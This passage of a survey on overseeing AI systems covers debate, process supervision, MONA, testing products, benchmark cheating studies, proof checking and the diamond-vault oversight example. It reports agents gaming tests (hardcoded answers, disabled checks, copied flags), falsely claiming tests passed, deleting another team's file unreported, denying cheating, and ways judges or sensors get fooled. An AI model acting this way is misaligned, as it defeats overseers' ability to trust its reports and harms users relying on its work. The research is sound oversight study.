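Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in a setting closer to an ordinary argument about facts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological topics, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially, with no tool for certifying quotations. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing, while consultancy produced no improvement.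 Accuracy was higher in the story experiments, at 84% and 88%, which fits the idea that certified evidence matters, though the questions and the judges' starting beliefs also differed.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. In an earlier study of COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and those who already held mainstream views benefited most.

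### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob could always tell which half was wrong, but finding the error isn't always so easy. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people, including on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

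Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime. Bob learns from a fast test that it isn't, but the test doesn't find its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

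Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, because the judge might realise that factoring is the harder problem. But for the physics questions they studied, they found no feature that separated obfuscated arguments from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step. Spot checks don't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The text contains the error, but neither the judge nor the debaters can feasibly find it.

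One response is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem this way. For a software change, the debater would have to document how and why every part of the code works, so debate would lose much of the brevity that made it attractive.

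Their own proposal is *prover–estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. She earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she got the direction right. Human judgement settles the final claim.

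Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being false, which already contradicts Alice's conclusion. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick inside that claim, his error shrinks to at most one point, so she gains little from a flaw that nobody can find.

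Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's average gains from false answers close to zero, using computing effort comparable to hers. His effort grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so each split must contain only a few. An honest Alice can win if she can answer every smaller question that might come up and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion.

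They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies favour the drug fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable ones are wrong. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of failing. By contrast, if a proof needs all of its 100 steps, a 1% chance of error in each step is compatible with the proof always containing exactly one error. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one, so it rejects both.

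These guarantees are mathematical results that assume idealised debaters and a human judge whose answers at the last step are always right. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error. A July 2026 revision corrected it by changing the definition of stability. The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues used a simpler form of debate, so it doesn't test this one.

### Labelling the steps

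Process supervision also divides work into parts, but the judge assesses every part and there is no opponent. Someone first has to label the steps, as people did for Lightman and colleagues. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a quicker scheme, in which annotators look for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that makes the right solution unreachable unless it is revised. Earlier steps count as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect.

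A reward model then learns to predict the labels. For each step it estimates the probability that the step is correct, given the question and the steps so far. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies these probabilities to score a whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Five steps at 95% each give a score of 0.77. If one of them falls to 30%, the score drops to 0.24. Developers can use such scores to pick the best of several solutions or as rewards in training.

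Checking each step can reveal failures that the final answer doesn't show, such as two mistakes that cancel out. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers, found that feedback on final answers was enough to get accurate answers and needed fewer labels. To reduce errors in the reasoning, the researchers needed feedback on steps or something that approximated it. Lightman and colleagues later found that feedback on steps could improve final answers too. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), their method improved performance on mathematics problems by about 8% over training on final answers.

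Researchers have since extended the method beyond mathematics, for example to laboratory instructions in *BioPRM* (2026). Labeling the steps remains the main difficulty. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that the steps are fully readable, but deciding whether each one is valid may take human experts or formal verification.

Many developers therefore generate labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a model continues from a given step many times and the step is scored by how often the model reaches the right answer. If six out of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score measures whether the model can still succeed after the step, not whether the step is correct, so a mistake that the model usually notices and fixes gets a high score. A reward model trained on these labels assesses individual steps, but the labels themselves come from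 checking final answers.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on final answers more directly. It trains a model to write a verdict on each step and on the whole solution, but rewards only the overall verdict. The step verdicts should improve if the model needs them to get the overall verdict right.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) says that automatic labels can still be worse than labels from people or AI judges. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that finding the first error remains difficult. Learned step judges can be biased, so *VeriGate* (2026) tries to use them while keeping reliable checks of the final answer.

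An agent's actions can be harder to judge than a line of algebra, which is right or wrong when the model writes it. It may not be clear until later whether an agent should have opened a certain file. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate the value of such actions from their eventual results. When a step uses a document the system has looked up, *PRO-Step* (2026) checks both the logic and whether the passage supports the step. The second check is somewhat like using certified quotations to support a debater's claim.

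### Judging actions before their results

The research organisation Ought (2022) made a broader case for supervising process, using the example of a system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. A developer could train the system on financial returns, which rewards decisions that look good in hindsight. The developer could instead train it to recommend decisions that look good in advance to a person who uses AI tools to evaluate them carefully.

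Ought gives two reasons to prefer the second approach. In the short term, some tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, have no outcomes available to train on. In the long term, a powerful system trained on a measure of outcomes may raise that measure in ways that have catastrophic effects.

One objection to process supervision is that steps can look good and still lead to a bad result. A company might have a convincing case for every hire and every launch and still lose money, and a supervisor who read only the reasoning would not find out. A reader of Ought's post made a related objection, that people's limited time for supervision may be better spent specifying the desired outcome.

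Whether process or outcome feedback is better depends partly on the available measure of success. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* recommends outcome feedback when that measure is reliable and complete, and process feedback otherwise. People who supervise process can still learn from results. For example, a manager can study last year's failed launches to make better judgements about this year's proposals, without training directly rewarding the system for whatever raised the returns.

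*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns this idea into a training rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total reward over the whole task. MONA adjusts it to increase only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without waiting to see what happens.

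Suppose an agent writes the tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, the agent can be rewarded for writing very easy tests because the program later passes them. Under MONA, that later reward doesn't affect how the agent learns to write tests. Easy tests earn approval only if the overseer thinks they are good, so the agent has no incentive to set up a later success by means the overseer doesn't understand.

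The agent can still learn to take single actions that look better than they are. *MONA* accepts this because single-step problems should be easier to address than strategies spread over many steps. Training may also encourage a harmful action if the overseer can't foresee the harm, and a good plan whose value the overseer can't recognise may earn no approval.

### Unraised facts, shared premises and unwritten steps

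A judge who reads only a debate can't take account of a fact that neither debater mentions. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, poor choice of quotations by the debater with the right answer contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates. Often the debater didn't use a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. A better debater could fix this, but skill doesn't help if the airline dropped a booking after confirming it and neither debater knows.

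Debaters may also share a false premise, especially when they are copies of one model, as in the studies by Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues. Suppose both believe that a passport takes two weeks when it now takes six. Neither has a reason to challenge the claim, so their debate about a holiday in Bali could read the same as if the claim were true. A judge of reasoning steps has the same problem when every step follows from the false premise. A check like the one in *PRO-Step* can catch a premise that the retrieved passage doesn't support, but not an error in the passage itself.

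Finally, a model may take a step that it doesn't write down. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, both debaters reasoned privately before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent could read that reasoning. Similarly, if an agent deletes a file between two reported steps, a judge who sees only the reported steps has no sign of the deletion, though a log kept by other software would show it.

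## Inspecting the artifact: tests, proof checkers and reviewers

A judge who has the finished product can test it instead of relying on its maker's account. If an agent reports that its program sorts lists correctly, the judge can run the program on a list and check the output. The judge can also try awkward inputs, change one part to see what else changes, or compare the results of an old and a new version on the same data. The agent's explanation doesn't affect the results, as long as the agent can't alter the tests or the machine that runs them.

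The product may also contain everything that determines its behaviour. For example, the source code of a small, self-contained program determines its output for every possible input. But there are usually far too many inputs to try, so most judges check a few and infer the output for the rest.

### A function that passes three tests

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that takes a year and reports whether it is a leap year. In the modern calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The user supplies three tests, for 2023, 2024 and 2000. At least three different functions pass them all:

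| Year | Correct rule | "Divisible by 4" | Stored answers ("yes" for 2000 and 2024, otherwise "no") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (tested) | No | No | No |
| 2024 (tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 (tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2028 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2100 | No | Yes | No |

A judge who has only the three test results can't tell these functions apart, so both faulty versions are blind spots of the results. Anyone who knows the calendar could find the mistake in seconds by reading the source code. Reading helps less with a million lines of code, and no feasible amount of it would reveal the cryptographic backdoors described earlier.

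Even the correct function can fail a user who is indexing British parish registers. Britain kept the Julian calendar until 1752, so 1700 had a 29 February there, and the function gives the wrong answer. A judge who can read the code but doesn't know about the registers has no reason to object, because nobody wrote that requirement down.

Other failures leave no trace in the function. The agent might have copied the rule from a website that the user had put off limits, instead of working it out. It might have deleted a colleague's file to make room for its work. Later, someone might connect the function to a payroll system that stores years as two digits, so that 2100 arrives as 0, which is divisible by 400. The code would be the same if none of this had happened, so testing or reading it would not expose these failures.

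### Passing tests and doing the task

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source software projects and runs tests on the code they write. The research organisation METR studied how often the people who maintain such projects would accept a change that passes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that they would turn down roughly half. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

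Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would reject between half and two-thirds of the changes that passed automated tests, depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. Maintainers also reject some human work, so METR used their verdicts on human-written changes to adjust for inconsistency.

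daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, lists three reasons for rejection: poor code quality, damage to unrelated code, and failures of the core function. Badly organised code can still fix the bug, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the code doesn't work. But when a fix fails or breaks something else, the tests have missed a functional error. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and worked without a chance to revise after comments, which a human contributor would have.

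Security is a common example of a requirement that tests leave out. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a repair can pass all the existing tests and still leave in place the vulnerability it was supposed to remove. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that people often write tests in open-source projects to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

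Tests sometimes run on the wrong code. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had changed a copy of Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The tests passed only when Python loaded an older copy already installed on the machine. The agent noticed this, decided it was good enough, and reported that all tests passed, which was true only of the older copy.

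In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how well products meet requirements that the visible tests don't cover. They gave coding agents 25 tasks: ten to build a new AI agent from a written description, ten to add features to an existing one, and five to improve an existing agent's benchmark score. For the building and feature tasks, the coding agent received the full requirements and two example cases for testing its work along the way. The researchers then froze the product and ran it on six cases that the coding agent had never seen.

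Eleven of the 50 attempts to build a new agent finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but those eleven products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One had its two examples written into the code, much like the leap-year function with stored answers.

The hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out. Scores could therefore have dropped because agents fitted their products to the examples, or because they handled the examples properly but neglected the rest of the description. The score-improvement tasks give a cleaner comparison, because their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. In those tasks, the products gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. One product, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, used keywords to recognise the kinds of task in the examples and apply prepared instructions. Its score rose by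 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

### Cheating that the result doesn't show

NIST defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators intended a task to measure and how they implemented it. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a newer version of the software. In *grader gaming*, it exploits the scoring, for example by disabling the checks inside a test.

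A disabled check may still be visible in the final code. Solution contamination is harder to find in the product. The clearest case is capture the flag, a type of cybersecurity exercise in which the agent has to break into a system and return a secret string, the flag, as proof. The string is the same whether the agent broke in or found it in an online walkthrough, so an evaluator needs a record of what the agent did to tell which happened.

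NIST's review of its transcripts, published in late 2025, also gave minimum rates of cheating. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, the rates were at least 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, the rate was at least 4.8%, because models crashed the target server with generic attacks instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

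*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) later found far more cheating. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. About 15% of attempts therefore passed by cheating, roughly 50 times NIST's minimum for Cybench. The two studies covered different models and used different methods, so the ratio doesn't measure a trend. But the later results show that a pass rate may reveal little about the skill a benchmark is supposed to test.

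Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. With these instructions, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The institute defines cheating as any shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In 475 runs per model, the rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal the cheating, because they didn't consistently acknowledge it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

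*ImpossibleBench* (2025) detects cheating from the test result alone, using tests that contradict the written instructions. In the leap-year example, the instructions would state that 2100 is not a leap year, while a test would require the opposite. An agent that follows the instructions has to fail, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating. Leading models often passed, and stronger models generally passed more often. NIST adds that some models cheated in most cases. A pass doesn't reveal the motive, since an agent might think the test reflects what the user wants better than the instructions do. The method also works only on tasks that someone has made impossible, so it measures a model's tendency to cheat but can't identify which passes on an ordinary benchmark are genuine.

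An agent's tendency to cheat may depend on what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated, about the same as in the first round.

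The most recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

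| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts more than tampering with scores as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have passed this run.

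### What a computer-checked proof settles

In mathematics, and for some software, a computer can check a proof instead of only testing examples. Someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every symbol has an exact definition and each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement holds in every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many.

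Who wrote the proof doesn't matter, and nobody has to follow the argument, but the judge has to rely on the kernel that checks the proof and on the proof's starting assumptions. Lean, for example, lets an author mark a gap with a placeholder or add an extra assumption, but it can also list everything a proof assumes, which exposes both.

This makes proof checking a good way to verify work by AI systems. A Google DeepMind agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The problems came from a public collection of 353 written in formal language. Without a checker, experts would have had to search each argument for subtle mistakes.

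People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalises it like this:

for every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, with q − p ≤ 2

This statement allows p and q to be the same prime, which is easy to overlook. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, so a proof can take one, use it as both p and q, and finish in a few lines. Even a better kernel would accept this proof, because it is a correct proof of the statement as written. To express the conjecture, the statement should require q = p + 2.

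Checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking its proof, since a one-line statement may have a proof thousands of lines long. But the statement's meaning also depends on definitions elsewhere. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a reader who assumes ordinary arithmetic could misread a statement that uses subtraction.

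The same limit applies to proofs about software. Suppose the formal requirement for a sorting program is that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets this requirement. The requirement should also state that the output contains the same items as the input. A proof covers every input, including those that tests would miss, but it only shows that the program meets the requirements someone wrote down.

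### Programmers who reviewed an agent's code

A person who reads the code might catch what the tests miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who had at least basic Python skills. Each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks supplied with the task but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

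Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 misses, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but those extra checks often couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, a billing program had to subtract refunds, and the agent's code ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't either. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

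In 34 of the 43 misses, participants never produced a result that could have exposed the defect. In the other nine they did, but failed either to recognise what it meant or to fix the code. All 43 count as judge errors, since the participants had the code and the full requirements. But a participant who relied only on running the program, and never ran it on an input that exposed the defect, was in the same position as the judge with three leap-year tests.

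Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the difference may be time spent on the repair. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Success also depended heavily on the type of defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to code review in general.

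After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done. They resolved 51% of the silent defects in the second half, compared with 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but more of the checks they did were relevant to the defect. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

A reviewer who only reads code can miss failures, because code can look complete and still not work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues had an AI model review the source code of every new agent without running it. Excluding agents built by the weakest of the five models, the reviewer gave nearly the same average code score to agents that scored zero on the hidden cases (44.2) as to the others (45.8). Running the agents was much more informative, as 58% of 270 recorded runs on hidden cases failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the agent stopped with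 an error or ran out of time.

### What a product loses when it becomes text

AI judges often evaluate documents and spreadsheets using text that software has extracted from the files. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that this extraction can erase formulas, layout and links between files.

Suppose a spreadsheet has revenue of 100, costs of 60 and a profit of 40. The profit cell might contain a formula that subtracts costs from revenue, or someone might have typed in the number 40. If the extracted text contains only the values, it is a garbling of the file in Blackwell's terms, and it is the same in both cases. A judge who opens the file can tell the two apart by changing the revenue to 110, because the formula then gives a profit of 50, while the typed number stays at 40.

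Dücker and colleagues compared four automated judges on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers independently assessed each criterion, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The researchers also used 396 criteria from personal-assistant tasks such as managing a calendar and sending messages.

| Judge | What it could inspect | Errors, banking | Errors, personal assistant |
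|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf (the team's own) | The original files and the agent's tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The record of the run, without the files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | The files, through its own tools | 18.5% | 19.8% |

The banking results only weakly support the idea that lost structure causes many errors. Gandalf beat Archipelago by about one percentage point. On criteria that required tracing a figure from one sheet or file to another, where lost links should matter most, Gandalf did slightly worse, with an error of 15.4% against Archipelago's 14.5%. Dücker and colleagues note that many criteria stated the expected value, which makes them easier to check from text.

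The gap was much larger on the personal assistant's work, but the missing evidence was probably of a different kind. Many of those criteria concerned whether the agent had sent a message or created an event, which a snapshot of files may not show. AutoRubric had no files, but it had the record of the agent's tool calls and made about a third as many errors as Archipelago. As in the comparison by Sanayei and colleagues, though, the judges differ in design as well as in the evidence available to them.

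### Whether more tests would be enough

One could reply that most of these problems call for more tests, including hidden ones. How much they help depends on how often the product fails. If it gives a wrong result for a share p of all inputs, and an evaluator tries n inputs at random, then

P(every test passes) = (1 − p)ⁿ

In the 400 years from 2001 to 2400, the leap-year function with stored answers is wrong for 96 years, and the "divisible by 4" function is wrong for three. Ten hidden tests on random years have a 94% chance of exposing the stored answers but only a 7% chance of exposing the "divisible by 4" mistake. The evaluator would need about 400 random tests for a 95% chance of exposing that mistake, but one who knows the leap-year rule could expose it with a single test of the year 2100.

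Hidden tests are therefore very effective at catching products that fit only the visible examples, as the AgentSWE results also suggest. They are less effective at catching rare errors unless someone thinks of an input that triggers them. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues failed most often at that step.

Another remedy, showing the agent more tests, has had mixed results. Wang, Qian and colleagues varied the number of visible cases in two of their building tasks. Going from none to two raised the average hidden score by 34.3 points in one task and 29.3 in the other. Going from two to four made almost no difference in the first and lowered the score from 33.5 to 15.2 in the second. Each condition had only three attempts, so the drop may not be reliable.

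More tests can also check requirements that nobody had written down, but only after someone has thought of them. If a maintainer rejects a change because it breaks another part of the project, developers can add a test for that. Each new test may reject valid solutions that its writer didn't foresee, the fault OpenAI found in tests written for one specific change.

Tests on a product cannot show that the agent copied it, however many an evaluator runs. NIST (2025) therefore expects evaluators to rely more on transcript analysis to find out how agents solved tasks, not just whether they did. Detecting damage outside the product requires a third kind of check. In Gray Swan's storage scenario, an evaluator could test whether the other team's file still exists, but that evidence would come from the world because the test would examine the shared store rather than the product.

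## Observing the world: outcomes and their limits

The main argument for outcome monitoring is that outcomes don't depend on what the agent reports. In Gray Swan's storage scenario, for example, whether the other team's file is still in the shared store doesn't depend on the agent's account. Outcomes are especially useful when judges lack the expertise to assess a system's reasoning. Someone who can't follow the reasoning behind a new medical treatment can still find out whether the patients recovered.

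### Rewards from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make this case for training. Developers usually train language models on *human prejudgement*, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has observed its effects. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, which measure those effects. An expert might approve a cake recipe after reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was tasty. People can therefore supply both kinds of reward, but they can only give a grounded one after observing the result.

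Their main argument is that prejudgement limits what a system can learn, because raters won't reward a better strategy if they don't recognise that it is better. They cite AlphaProof as a system that learned without this limit. It is a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. A proof checker inspects an artifact, by the definitions used here, so the example supports rewards that don't depend on human opinion, but not specifically rewards from the world. Ought starts from a similar distinction but recommends the opposite, rewarding decisions that look good in advance.

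A grounded reward still has to measure the right thing. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could ask a system to "improve my fitness", and a trained network would combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. The user's reported satisfaction would then adjust the combination. This adjustment matters because each signal can improve without the user getting fitter, as when beta blockers lower resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton expect that people could often correct a bad reward by trial and error, but they don't guarantee it.

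The history of science gives some support to the argument for outcomes. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light waves, and that physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science corrects such errors well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well where testing is harder, as in psychology.

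Peer review works more like a reward model or a debate, because it rewards work that other experts find convincing. Many psychology findings that passed peer review later failed to replicate. Markets combine the two approaches. Investors can fund a promising drug years before its trial ends, but they lose money if the trial fails, so they have a reason to predict the outcome accurately. Outcomes don't explain all scientific progress, though. Mathematicians make progress without experiments, and a company that profits from a discovery may keep it secret.

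In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how outcome rewards affect training. They trained four copies of one model to operate a simulated Android phone. A program rewarded one copy based on the state of the phone after each attempt, such as whether a file existed. An AI judge rewarded the others based on up to 48 screenshots from each run. The team also measured how often each source of reward agreed with human annotators.

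| Source of the reward | Agreement with annotators | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the phone's state | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The copy trained on the state check did best, but the researchers used the same program to measure every copy's final success, so they treat that copy's score as an upper bound. The agreement figures also need care, because the annotators worked from screenshots, recorded actions and the agent's reasoning, and the program may have been right where it disagreed with them.

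State checks also take work because someone has to write one for each task, so many tests of phone agents use AI judges instead. This limit comes from the effort required, since the information is on the phone and can be extracted.

### The sensor between the world and the judge

Overseers who monitor outcomes rely on instruments, such as a camera, a database query or a blood test, and each has its own blind spots.

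OpenAI ran into this problem in 2017, when it used people's choices between video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand ended up hovering between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. More attentive viewers would not have solved the problem, because the video didn't show how far the hand was from the object. The researchers added lines to the scene so that the same judges could see depth.

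*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, addresses what to do when a camera can be fooled and nobody can fix it. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners can see the diamond only on a video feed. A thief might take the diamond and leave a false picture in front of the camera. The system may know that the diamond is gone, so the owners would like to train a "reporter", an addition to the system that answers questions using what the system knows.

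A reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would conclude can do as well in training as one that answers from the system's own information.

| What happened | What the video shows | Reporter that uses the system's information: is the diamond there? | Reporter that predicts the viewer's conclusion: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
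| A thief took it | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it and left a false picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training examples come only from the first two situations, the answers don't favour either reporter. If people also label examples of the third, they will wrongly answer "yes", and training will favour the reporter that predicts their mistake. A scale under the diamond would expose this particular theft, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that would still work if something could falsify every sensor. They left the problem open.

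The camera shows a false picture, but anyone who opened the vault would find the stand empty. Anyone claiming that a failure cannot be observed in the world therefore has to specify the instruments, just as anyone making a claim about a transcript has to specify which records the judge receives.

Phone screenshots have a similar limit, although they belong to the transcript when software captures them during the agent's run. Wang, Gu and colleagues collected 931 runs by four agents in 68 apps. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, they found 48 cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. In seven of these, the agent had succeeded but the result never appeared on the screen, which the researchers call *invisible state change*. For example, one agent added songs to a playing queue from a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed what was in it.

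The screenshots did not show what was in the queue, but the full record included the agent's "Add to queue" actions, which were some evidence of its contents. Human annotators who reviewed the record marked the run as a success. A judge would have had to inspect the queue itself to be certain.

A screen can also suggest a result that doesn't exist. In another run, the agent had to create a note with a given name and text. Both appeared in the editor, and the judges accepted the run, but the agent had never saved the note, so the phone contained no such file. A careful judge might have noticed that the screen showed an unsaved draft. A program could have checked for the file without interpreting the screen.

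### Right results by wrong means

An agent can also break the rules and still leave the world in the right state. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this *corrupt success*. Advani notes that no run can be both a corrupt success and a false success.

Cao and colleagues, who work for the travel technology company Amadeus, studied three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then read the transcripts alongside the company rules and checked six things:

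- whether the agent's actions followed the rules
- whether it described the rules correctly
- whether it had done what it claimed to have done
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data correctly
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

The researchers counted a success as corrupt if it failed any of these checks.

| Model | Tasks | Passed the benchmark | Also passed all six checks | Successes that were corrupt |
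|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

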